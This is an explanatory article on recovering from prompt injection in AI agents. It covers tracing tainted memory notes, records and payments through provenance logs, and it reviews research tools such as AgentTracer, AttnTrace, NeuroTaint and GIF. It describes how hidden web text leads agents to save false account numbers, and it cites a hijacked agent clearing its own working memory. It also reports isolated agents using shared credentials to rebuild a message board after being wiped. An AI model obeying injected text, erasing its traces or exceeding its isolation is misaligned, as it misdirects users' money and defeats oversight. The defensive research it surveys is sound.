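# Taint and recall: tracing and reversing what an AI agent wrote after prompt injection

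## How injected instructions end up in lasting writes

Taint and recall is a way of repairing the damage after an AI agent has followed instructions that an attacker hid in something it read. Taint is a mark showing that a piece of data came from, or was influenced by, a source that should not have been trusted. Recall means finding every note, record, message and payment that should carry the mark, reversing those that can still be reversed, and disclosing those that can't. Security engineers have long used taint tracking to follow untrusted input through a program, and manufacturers use "recall" for calling back a faulty batch that has already left the factory.

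### Agents, tools and memory

A large language model on its own takes in text and outputs text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and lets it take actions. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on tracing the origins of agents' memories, describes a host process that calls the model repeatedly and, between turns, runs tools and consults stored notes. A tool is any function the host makes available, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or transferring money. To use one, the model outputs a structured request, the tool call, which names the function and its inputs. The host, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives on its next turn. This growing text, which includes the user's requests, the tool results and the model's own output, is called the conversation.

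A write is any lasting change an agent makes through a tool call, such as a memory note, a file edit, a database update, a sent message or a payment. Tool calls that only look something up are not writes. Memory notes go into persistent memory, a store that outlives the conversation. The agent saves a fact or a rule there, such as a client's preference for invoices in euros, and the host can retrieve it weeks later and paste it into a new conversation.

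Prompt injection works because everything reaches the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text in a document that looks like an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read during its normal work. The text that carries them is the contaminated source. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler documented, in which hidden instructions on malicious websites led agents to make unauthorised payments.

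Microsoft points out, in an account of its own memory safeguards, that an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt if the agent has no memory. Memory removes that limit. In Microsoft's hypothetical case, a user opens a shared document with hidden formatting, and the assistant processes it with no visible effect. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers the hidden instructions, and the assistant saves content the attacker chose to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) calls this cross-session stored prompt injection and treats it as more a problem of what the system keeps than of any one exchange.

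*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a saved instruction changes an agent's later decisions. In its example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the firm to reimburse, but an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and the agent saves that as a default rule. The note then disappears. When the user asks for a routine expense summary in a new session, the agent produces a complete one with Harbor Clearing as the recipient. The benchmark has 288 cases on this pattern, 192 of them with the instruction in outside content. In those 192 cases, once the agent had saved the rule, the rule redirected the later decision in 59% to 76% of tasks, depending on which of four combinations of agent and model the researchers ran. In 56% of the episodes with a saved rule, the agent adopted the attacker's value, finished the job and showed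 no anomaly along the way, which would make the change hard to notice.

These figures measure what a rule does once it is in memory. They are weaker evidence of how easily it gets there, because the first session openly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention and allows one follow-up if the agent has saved nothing. Some current coding agents are hard to persuade to overwrite their own memory files, while others resist little. *MemSecBench* (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of memory store, agent software and model. On average, malicious content passed the first writing checkpoint in 91% of cases, and about half of all cases ended in the external consequence the attacker had specified.

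### Why clearing the conversation undoes no write

Restarting the conversation does not undo what a misbehaving agent has written. As El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, "rolling back the message history does not roll back the world." They study drift, an agent's departure from its task, whether caused by an injection or by the agent's own confusion. If the agent only read things while off course, and the cause was a passing error, restarting from an earlier point is enough. If the cause is still there, such as a poisoned document in the mailbox, the restarted agent will read it again and needs a warning about it. Once the agent has written anything, each write needs its own operation to restore or offset it. When even one write has no operation that restores the earlier state, El Hamraoui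 and colleagues hold that no fully automatic recovery is safe and that a person must take over. Their own system is more cautious and hands the incident to a person as soon as it finds any write.

Persistent memory makes a restart even less useful because the new conversation draws on the same store. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes an agent that reads a malicious reference file saying that future reimbursement questions should go to a restricted document. The agent saves this as a workflow note and keeps opening the restricted document in later sessions. Uyar ran two such scenarios three times each on a live model without any repair, and in all six runs the attack still worked in a later session.

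Clearing the conversation first can do harm. The conversation is often the clearest record of what the agent had read before each write, so an operator who wipes it without keeping a copy loses that evidence and still has all the damage to repair.

### Prevention, detection and recovery

Prevention is meant to keep injected text from steering the agent at all, for example by isolating untrusted content or training the model to rank its user's instructions above a document's. Detection is meant to catch an injection or its effects. Microsoft describes both in its 365 Copilot assistant, where classifiers strip suspected injections before the assistant saves a memory, and an audit log records memory updates so that security staff can investigate them. Recovery starts after these have failed or come too late, when the bad writes are already in place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in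 LLM Agents* (2026) also includes containment, which limits the damage a hijacked agent can do through narrow permissions or human approval of risky actions.

Researchers have given recovery very little attention. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a November review of attacks on agents, sorts 452 safeguards from 98 sources by purpose: 247 for prevention, 141 for detection, 48 for containment, 14 for correction and 2 for recovery. The recovery category covers such things as revoking access, keeping audit trails and notifying people downstream, while memory clean-up and rollback count as corrective. Taint and recall needs both kinds, so the fairer total is 16, or 3.5%. Before they resolved their differences, the two coders agreed on a safeguard's type in only 69% of the comparable records. Relabelling might move a few entries, but hardly enough to change the large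 gap between these 16 and the 388 safeguards for prevention and detection.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026), a survey, coded 435 works, most of them on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving that information and 200 with writing it. Only 27 expose any rollback mechanism, a way to return to an earlier state, and none reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues call their figures scoping estimates, not a census. But they deliberately searched for rollback work, in databases and distributed systems as well as in AI, so the sample, if anything, overstates how common such work is. The 27 also cover quite different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect already committed outside the system, such as a payment.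 Work on the last of these is rarer still. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record the evidence behind their actions, also lists recovery as an open problem.

Papers that measure recovery have begun to appear, but they use different terms for it. Uyar writes about post-compromise recovery and calls the method selective replay, in which the system reruns a step on clean inputs to rebuild the sound part of what it produced. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the term cascade repair in *MEMOREPAIR*, because a correction to a source must also reach the summaries, cached results and learned procedures that depend on it. *MemTX* (2026) uses typed cascading repair, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses dependency-guided rollback repair, and *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses memory repair.

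The names differ slightly in scope. Zhao and colleagues start from any source that someone has deleted or corrected, or that a software change has made obsolete, whether or not an attacker was involved. Uyar assumes that the operator already knows the contaminated source, and doesn't address past outputs or outside effects. *MemTX* goes beyond memory by offsetting an agent's reversible tool actions and logging the irreversible ones as leaked. Taint and recall covers the whole job, from finding the source to accounting for the money.

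### An office assistant and its eight writes

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that takes notes, books rooms, keeps supplier records and drafts email. The assistant reads a supplier's web page, where an attacker has added hidden text containing a false bank account number for the supplier and an instruction to save it for future use.

The fraud itself is old. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), an article from a British accountancy body, describes an Australian construction firm that in 2024 paid an AU$900,000 invoice sent from a supplier's genuine email address. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details, and the firm's bank later recouped most of the money. The accounts team had only one false invoice to deal with, but an assistant that keeps notes and edits records can copy a false account number into half a dozen places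 before anyone questions it.

| Write | What the agent does | Had the page been clean |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Saves a meeting note, before it reads the page | The same note |
| W2 | Saves a memory note with the false account number | No false number in memory |
| W3 | Books a room for an unrelated meeting | The same booking |
| W4 | Writes a weekly summary that paraphrases W2 beside four true facts | A summary with the four true facts |
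| W5 | Enters the false number in the purchasing database | The supplier's record stays correct |
| W6 | Adds a paragraph with the number to a shared document, which a colleague later edits elsewhere | No such paragraph, or a correct one |
| W7 | Emails the number to two people outside the company | No such email, or a correct one |
| W8 | Two days later, a second agent pays a €4,200 invoice using the changed supplier record | The money goes to the supplier |

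A derived write is one that would have been different, or absent, without the contaminated source. Six of the eight writes qualify, all except W1 and W3. Exposure to the source is not enough: the poisoned text was still in the assistant's conversation when it made the booking in W3, but it would have booked the same room anyway. A derived write also doesn't have to look suspicious. The company may well have owed the €4,200, and a payment would have gone out that day anyway, so the page changed only the recipient.

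Quick ways of finding the six tainted writes are unreliable. An operator who marks everything the assistant wrote after reading the page will catch five of them but will also mark W3. This is over-tainting, and it discards sound work. Searching for the false account number risks the opposite error, a missed flow, if the paraphrase in W4 mentions the supplier's new account without the digits. The operator who marks only the assistant's writes will also miss W8, because a different agent made it. That agent never opened the page, and its log shows a routine payment to a supplier on file. A provenance graph connects W8 to the attack. It records sources and writes, with an arrow from each item to whatever was derived from it, here from the page to W5 and from W5 to W8.

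The six writes also differ in how fully the operator can reverse them. W2 is a candidate for withdrawal, which means taking an item out of use so that no agent can retrieve or act on it, whether or not the operator also deletes it. Withdrawing all of W4 would lose four true facts. For W5, the operator needs to restore the database record's old value, which is possible only if somebody kept it. For W6, restoring the document's previous version would also erase the colleague's later edits. W7 and W8 had external effects, which are consequences in systems or minds that the operator does not control. The main remedy for those is compensation, a new action, such as a correction or a refund, that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. Any influence of the page that remains after these remedies is the residue. For example, one of the two outsiders may already have copied the number into their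 own supplier list.

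## Recording where each write came from and finding the contaminated source

Sometimes an operator starts a recall knowing the contaminated source, perhaps because a security firm has reported the web page, and has to find what the agent made from it. In other cases the operator knows only that a payment was misdirected and has to find out why. Both searches depend on the same log.

### What the log has to record

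The log needs an entry for every input the agent receives, every call to the model and every write. In Uyar's recovery system, entries are immutable, and each lists the identifiers of its parents, the earlier entries that went into it. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for teams of agents, records the parents automatically. When an agent saves a note, the note inherits the identifiers of every memory the agent had retrieved and every source the agent could see. A newer note never overwrites an older one, and two notes with the same meaning stay separate, so each keeps its own ancestry.

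Identifiers and parents are enough to draw the provenance graph, but a recall also needs a time, an author and a prior value for each write. The time matters because records change. If the second agent had paid the supplier the day before W5 changed the account number, the money would have gone to the right account, even though the payment relied on the same database record. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a system for containing faults in teams of agents, therefore counts an item as tainted only if it used another item after that item became tainted. The author field separates the assistant's paragraph in the shared document (W6) from the colleague's later edits. The prior value for W5 is the supplier's old account number, which the operator needs to restore the record. A recall also needs the full text of each input, not just a web address, because the attacker can remove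 the hidden instructions from the page the next day.

The host should write these entries, since an agent reporting on itself may leave things out. In Zhan and colleagues' system, agents never hold credentials for the devices they control and instead pass every message and action to a local service. When one agent hands a task to another, the service logs the handover and queues the task in a single database transaction, so neither can happen without the other. Across seven test workflows, the whole system took 0.7% to 4.5% longer than a bare version.

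An immutable log creates a legal problem. Ding and colleagues point out that erasing a person's data at their request would break the rule against changing the log. The log also preserves the poisoned text, so it has to be stored somewhere the agents don't search for memories.

### Following the arrows forward

Zhao and colleagues define the affected set in one line. If F is the set of contaminated sources, then

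C(F) = Reach(F),

which is everything reachable from F along the influence arrows of the provenance graph. Some memory systems also link notes on similar topics to help with retrieval, but those links don't count. F is part of C(F), so the derived writes are what remains after taking the sources out.

For the office assistant, the log would ideally contain the following.

| Write | Parents, apart from the user's request | Prior value to keep |
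|---|---|---|
| W1, meeting note | None | None, the note is new |
| W2, memory note | The page | None, the note is new |
| W3, room booking | None | The room was free |
| W4, weekly summary | W2 and the notes behind four true facts | None, the summary is new |
| W5, supplier record | The page | The old account number |
| W6, shared document | The page | The text without the new paragraph |
| W7, email | The page | None |
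| W8, payment | W5 and the invoice | The old balance, though restoring that figure would not return the money |

Here F contains only the supplier's page. One step along the arrows leads to W2, W5, W6 and W7. A second step leads from W2 to W4 and from W5 to W8. A third step reaches nothing new, so the search stops with the page and the six writes derived from it.

The search is very sensitive to missing arrows. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the influence arrows from a complete graph, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service after the repair. When they dropped 5%, 61.8% stayed in service. One missing arrow hides everything the search could have reached only through it. Without the arrow from W5 to W8, for instance, the €4,200 payment looks clean, and so does anything a later agent bases on it.

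Reachability can also include too much, because an item may descend from a source and still be correct. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) examines this for agents whose stored facts later change. A graph whose arrows were drawn by a language model omitted 44–45% of the structural descendants, yet repairs based on it still fixed 97–100% of the memories that had become wrong. The experiments did not include attacks, however. A planted instruction can bias a note without making any sentence in it false, so an operator would be unwise to skip that many descendants after an injection.

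### When a write inherits everything in the context

The arrows in the table show which texts the model actually used, but a log can record only which texts were in the model's context (the text it received) when it requested a write. The simplest rule is to assume that the model used them all, so once a source enters the context, every later write in that conversation inherits its taint. Zhan and colleagues apply this rule unless an agent declares which inputs it relied on.

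If the log is complete, the rule catches every derived write, but it over-taints by also marking the room booking, W3. The over-tainting grows over time because any later conversation that retrieves the weekly summary, W4, becomes tainted from that point on, including any unrelated work the assistant does in it. Drawing fewer arrows requires estimating what the model took from each text, which is harder.

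FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies the same rule through labels. It gives each piece of data one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality (such as public or private). The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that covers both. Whatever the agent produces from several inputs gets the join of their labels, so combining trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result, and combining public and private data gives a private one.

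Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a bug report. The report is labelled untrusted and public because anyone could have written it. It contains hidden instructions to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file, which makes the whole context private, and then blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public material. If the hidden instructions had been to overwrite a file, FIDES would have blocked that too, because the file-writing tool cannot run while untrusted text is in the context.

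With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. Practical attacks got through when the policy checks were off, so the labels alone don't block attacks. A recall can still use the labels to find what the untrusted text reached.

For a recall, though, the label "untrusted" is too coarse, because an office assistant that reads outside email all day would soon apply it to nearly everything it writes. A more useful label is the set of identifiers of all the sources behind an item. The join of two such labels is their union, and the operator can find C(F) by looking up every item whose label includes a member of F. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives the same definition in terms of ancestry, where an item belongs to the set if any of its ancestors does. In its example, Alice tells an agent her new door code on Monday. The agent writes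 a summary of the day and a separate note about the code, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The profile belongs to the set even though the agent didn't reread Alice's message to write it.

Labels also have to persist after the conversation ends. FIDES checks a tool call against everything the model has read in the current run. Two days after W5, the second agent starts a new run and looks up the supplier. If nobody has labelled the lookup tool, FIDES treats the record as trusted, and the payment goes through. Microsoft lists this default among the system's current limitations. A FIDES tool can attach a label to each item it returns, so the fix is to store the label in the database row beside the account number and have the tool return both.

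Recording the source of each memory entry helps a great deal in removing planted ones. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agents' memory operations, reports a test with 30 adversarial entries of five kinds in a memory store. The score measures how well a procedure removes these entries, keeps the useful ones and prevents the bad ones from coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Deleting entries by their recorded source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures, and eradicated four of the five kinds. A set of content detectors scored 0.036 because they look for leaked secrets and the typical wording of injections, while the planted entries were plausible falsehoods.

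Labels help locate the damage but don't repair it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), agents protected only by flow labels kept leaking the unwanted content as often as agents that made no attempt to forget it.

### Working back from a bad write

Suppose the first sign of trouble is a call from the supplier asking where the €4,200 is. Using the log, the operator can trace the payment, W8, to the supplier's record, and then use the record's history to find W5. Finding the source of W5 can be harder, because the model call that produced it may have had dozens of emails, notes and web pages in its context. If the false number appears exactly in one of them, a text search will find it. Otherwise the operator needs a way to rank the possible sources.

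*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point where an agent's actions depart from what its user asked for. It starts from one suspicious tool call and keeps only the part of the log between that call and the nearest earlier user request. A language model then reads the reasoning the agent recorded before each tool call and identifies which earlier material prompted that call. The resulting graph of decisions can connect two calls even if no data passed between them.

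The method next expands the user's request into a set of permitted steps, using prepared rules about what each kind of operation normally involves. Sending a report, for example, may require finding and reading it first. Each tool call passes or fails based on its action, its target, and conditions such as an amount or a required confirmation. Starting from the suspicious call, the method follows the failed calls backwards until there are no more. If the chain ends at outside content, the method reports that content as the source.

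One of their cases shows why shared data isn't enough to link the steps of an attack. A user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. Hidden text on the download page leads the agent to register the attacker's access key, read the user's email, verify the account and clear its own working memory in between the legitimate steps. Reading the email and clearing the memory take no inputs, so a method that matches inputs to outputs cannot connect them to registering the key.

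Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two benchmarks. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified the log line where the malicious text entered in 94% of cases. It recovered 90% of the malicious tool calls, and 94% of the calls it reported were malicious. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94, while the best of seven alternatives found it in 76. AgentTracer's accuracy depends on the recorded reasoning. In another 100 cases, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers replaced the decision graph with the plain order of events.

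AgentTracer had one advantage in these tests, because every log contained an attack and the researchers supplied the right suspicious call to start from. An operator may well start from the wrong one. Starting from W8, AgentTracer would probably find no injection, because the second agent's user wanted the invoice paid, the agent paid the supplier on file, and no step departed from the request. It would have a much better chance starting from W5, which is in the assistant's own log. Yao and colleagues also tried 45 attacks that crossed from one session to another and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, but they regard that result as exploratory.

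AgentTracer also returns only the path from the source to the suspicious call. Starting from W5, it would not report the email, W7. The operator still has to run the forward search from the source to find the other affected writes.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) works at a finer scale, inside a single model call. It ranks the passages in the context by how much each contributed to the output, using attention weights. These are numbers the model computes as it generates text, and they determine how strongly each earlier token (a word or part of a word) affects the next one. The method splits the context into passages, typically of 100 words, and scores each by the average weight of its five highest-weighted tokens, because most of the others add only noise.

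A second problem is that an attacker may repeat the instruction, which spreads the model's attention over several copies and lowers the score of each. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and scores the passages in each sample separately. With fewer copies in each sample, the malicious passages stand out more. The final score of passage t is the average of e(b, t) over all 30 samples, where e(b, t) is the passage's score in sample b, or zero if the sample leaves it out.

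In the main test of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction at five random places in documents averaging roughly 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset. AttnTrace reported five passages each time. Of these, 96% to 99% were malicious, and they included 78% to 85% of all the malicious passages. It missed some because an instruction that straddles two passages makes both count as malicious, so a document could contain more than five. AttnTrace took 19 to 44 seconds per output, while TracLLM, an earlier method with nearly the same accuracy in this test, took 6 to 11 minutes. In a second test, the attacker planted five false passages in a database, and the context held 50 passages that a search had retrieved from it. AttnTrace found 89% to 96% of the false passages, and TracLLM found 79% to 89%.

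Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually reveal attention weights, so an operator has to run AttnTrace on an open model as a stand-in. In tests that used a small Llama model to trace GPT-5's outputs, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages, and removing the five top-ranked passages reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. However, the outputs were mostly answers to questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. AttnTrace also returns five passages whether or not any of them is malicious. A person can use the ranking to choose what to read first, but still has to decide whether there was an attack.

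### Starting wide and freezing what matters

Even under test conditions, AgentTracer picked the wrong entry point, or none, in about one case in seventeen. When the source is in doubt, it is safer to start the forward search from too many sources than too few. Uyar's proof that repaired memory is free of the attack requires the starting set to include every compromised source, but remains valid if the set includes others. Under the rule in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), if it isn't clear which message led to a rejected output, the search starts from that output and every untrusted message that was visible at the time.

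Leaving out a contaminated source lets the attack continue, whereas including a clean one only loses some sound work temporarily. The operator can narrow the set afterwards by reading each candidate's stored text or comparing the ancestors of several bad writes. For example, the false number appears in both W5 and W7, so an email the assistant opened only between those two writes can't explain W5. This comparison assumes a single source, so the operator should drop it if the evidence suggests there were two.

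The agents keep working in the meantime. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which an assistant read a corrupted device schedule, and raised the alarm 15 seconds after it began serving users. In a typical run, 7 wrong lamp commands had gone out by then and 13 more were to follow. Blocking the schedule stopped none of the 13, because its contents were already in the assistant's memory. Cancelling queued actions would have helped little more. Across seven other workflows, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alarm came, so a queue would have held at most one of them.

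Freezing whatever the forward search reaches does work. Zhan and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Full quarantine pauses every tainted task and holds its outputs. The narrower method calculates the least disruptive set of permissions to block so that no tainted task can carry out a protected action, such as switching a lamp. In 54 faulty runs, both methods stopped tainted tasks from carrying out any protected action after the alarm. Full quarantine preserved 83% of the healthy work in the median run, and the narrower method preserved all of it. Halting everything downstream in the original plan was just as safe but preserved only 38%.

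How well the narrower method works depends on its list of protected actions. The smart-home researchers left replies to users off theirs, so the assistant still gave about 33 tainted answers per run, as many as with no containment. For the company in the example, a reply that quotes the false account number is itself harmful, so the company should hold outgoing messages that give the supplier's bank details, as well as payments to the supplier and the notes W2 and W4. Room bookings can continue. These holds should be reversible, because the starting set will probably shrink. Zhan and colleagues gave their system the true source in these comparisons, so the figures don't include the disruption caused by freezing too much.

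### Where the trail breaks

A search can't find activity that is missing from the log. AgentTracer follows tool calls, but a program launched by an agent can change files or send data without any further tool call. Yao and colleagues suggest filling this gap with the operating system's records of file and network activity. Even a complete log can arrive too late. When Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided tainted actions after the alarm.

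If five agents share one database login, the log may not show which agent made a change, and revoking the login stops all five. Zhan and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

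People can also leave gaps in the record. If a colleague copies the account number from the shared document into a private spreadsheet, no arrow is added for that copy. Uyar's guarantee explicitly requires all influence between sessions to pass through logged items, so a single copy and paste is enough to void it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The operator can search the company's files for the number and ask everyone who opened the document whether they copied it, but this is slow and will miss a paraphrase.

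The worst case is a log that the agent can edit. AgentTracer assumes that the attacker can't alter the logs, yet in its own example the hijacked agent clears its working memory. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), only storage beyond the agent's reach survived an attack that also destroyed the backups, so logs should be kept out of its reach too. Before recovery, *ElephantAgent* (2026) compares each saved state with a digest, a short fingerprint recorded earlier, so that the operator doesn't restore a doctored version. Such protection still seems rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of logs that would reveal tampering. If the log has a gap, or the agent could have changed it, the operator should treat every write from that period as tainted until someone has checked it.

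## Deciding what the language model took from the contaminated text

To clear the room booking (W3), an operator has to work out which texts in the model's context changed what the model wrote. Clearing a write is risky because the recall leaves the damage in place if the page did influence that write.

### How a model call blurs the trail

A taint tracker can read the code of ordinary software to see which inputs reach which outputs, but a language model has no such code to read. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs based on real Python programs and sorted them into five levels by how much of the input survives the model call. At the highest level, the output repeats the input's exact words. At the second, it keeps the meaning but changes the wording, so "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication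 issue". At the third, the output summarizes the input, and at the fourth it keeps even less, such as a single-digit rating taken from a product review. At the lowest level, no trace of the input remains.

In the office example, W5 copies the false account number and W4 paraphrases it. If the assistant also labelled each supplier "verified" or "unverified", the page could change that one word, and a text search would not connect the label to the page.

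Injected text can also steer an agent without appearing in what the agent writes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email posing as a policy update that makes an agent forward customers' messages to an attacker. The forwarded messages are ordinary and contain nothing from the email. Delay makes tracing even harder. In another case from the paper, an agent saves a confidential forecast from a document and uses it in a report three days later. Neither session looks suspicious on its own, because the first ends with a normal save and the second starts with a normal lookup.

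### Two simple rules, scored

The simplest rule marks as tainted everything the assistant writes after reading the page, and everything other agents do with those writes. A much narrower rule marks only writes that contain the false account number.

Three measures help compare the rules for marking writes as derived from the contaminated text. Precision is the share of marked writes that are derived. Recall, used here in its statistical sense and not to mean reversing writes, is the share of derived writes that the rule marks. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

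| | Taint everything after the page | Match the account number |
|---|---|---|
| Writes marked | W2 to W8 | W2, W5, W6, W7 |
| Sound writes marked | W3 | None |
| Derived writes missed | None | W4, W8 |
| Precision | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 6/6 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Matching misses W4 because the summary leaves out the digits. It misses W8 because the payment order only names the supplier, and the payment software looks up the account number.

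The broad rule does well here mainly because the assistant made only one unrelated write after reading the page. If it had made 54 more unrelated writes that week, the rule would have marked 61 writes to catch the same six, for a precision of 10%. Coarse labels make this worse. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, keeps one label for each file and combines the labels of everything a command reads. With labels like these, the assistant's one paragraph in the shared document (W6) would taint the whole document, including the colleague's own text.

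### Matching meaning, then asking about causes

Cai and colleagues designed NeuroTaint as a middle course that audits the log after the agent has run. It starts with a provenance graph that has one node per tool call. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the taint labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note. A restored label isn't yet a finding. When the agent calls a sink (a tool that can have harmful effects, such as one that sends email or writes files), NeuroTaint checks every tainted source with a path to that call.

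It first looks for the source's content in the call, using four comparisons:

- **Planted marker.** NeuroTaint appends a random string to the text a tool returns. If the string turns up in the sink call, the agent copied it. This only works if NeuroTaint added the string before the agent read the text.
- **Shared wording.** It finds the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both texts and divides its length by that of the shorter text. The usual threshold is 15%.
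- **Shared meaning.** A small model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and NeuroTaint measures how similar the lists are. The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
- **Shared meaning by passage.** It repeats the comparison on chunks of the source, so that one planted paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found," and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. The answer is a prediction, because NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent, and the model rates its own confidence. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that also looks for the causes of tool calls, warns that attribution based on plausibility is easy to manipulate.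 An attacker who supplies a legitimate-sounding reason for a call might deceive both the agent and the judging model.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, the source is meant to influence the sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and counted it as flagged if NeuroTaint flagged at least three runs. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928. FIDES, the label-based system from Microsoft, found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522.

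That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of NeuroTaint's analysis. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, well above FIDES. FIDES found nothing in four of the 20 frameworks and missed 25 of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents, so many of its errors came from losing track of the data. An operator who stores labels with the data would have a stronger baseline. FIDES is also meant to enforce policies while an agent runs, and Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint is meant to detect.

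NeuroTaint's errors are more useful to an operator than its average performance. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's output was on the same topic as the tainted source but didn't come from it. Across 180 clean scenarios without that overlap, it raised one false alarm. It would therefore probably clear the room booking but flag an untainted note about the same supplier's invoices. Of the 13 flows it missed, seven had passed through several rounds of paraphrasing, so it may also miss flows into summaries like W4.

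The question about causes could also give the wrong answer for W8. The second agent's tool call would look identical without the page, so a judge comparing the two calls would probably conclude that the page didn't affect the payment. But the payment software read the account number from the record W5 changed. The operator can follow that link by record identifier, and needs predictions only where a model decided what to write.

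### Measuring influence inside the model

An operator with access to a model's internals can measure influence more directly. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a small random change to the embeddings of one passage would affect the next token. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens. If U is the change, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ, and Y is the next token, then the flow is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about U.

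Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they use an approximation:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

In this formula, I is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's internal state changes when the passage's embeddings change, W turns that state into a score for each possible next token, and F describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to those scores. The determinant combines the effects of nudges in all directions into one number. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains hidden instructions to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent follows them. GIF assigns 82 bits of flow to the hidden instructions, 27 to the system prompt with the employer's criteria, and 16 to the rest.

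Štorek and colleagues proved that the measure is locally sound, and they checked the proof by computer:

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ approaches zero.

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so for very small nudges GIF does not understate the true flow by more than that error, provided the model behaves smoothly around the prompt. But a recall depends on what would happen without the page, and deleting a page is not a small nudge. The theorem also covers only one next token, not a finished email. In practice, the system uses random sampling to estimate a quantity that takes less computation, so even the local bound holds only with a chosen probability. A low score is therefore not proof that the page left a write unaffected.

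The problem is clear when a model copies text confidently, because F approaches zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one token. A model copying an account number may be nearly certain of every digit, so GIF can be tiny even though the page supplied the whole number. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that such cases exist and tested how well several methods rank inputs that reached the output above inputs that did not, where chance is 50%. On the 20% of outputs where the models were most confident, GIF scored 63% to 75% and their own method, Sightline, scored 91% to 96%. The test used ordinary prompts from software projects, not attacks, and the researchers' own implementation of GIF.

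GIF can still help an operator decide what to read first. In one of its test cases, an agent sent an email to the attacker's address but left out the text the attacker wanted. The benchmark scored the attack as a failure, but GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the injected text. A recall would still need to find that email because it went to the attacker.

Sightline runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output and records how much attention each of the model's many attention heads gives to each input. If the model is closed, an open one can stand in for it with little loss of accuracy. High attention to an input doesn't prove that the model used it, so Sightline uses a simple statistical classifier that has learned from labelled examples which attention patterns go with inputs that reached the output.

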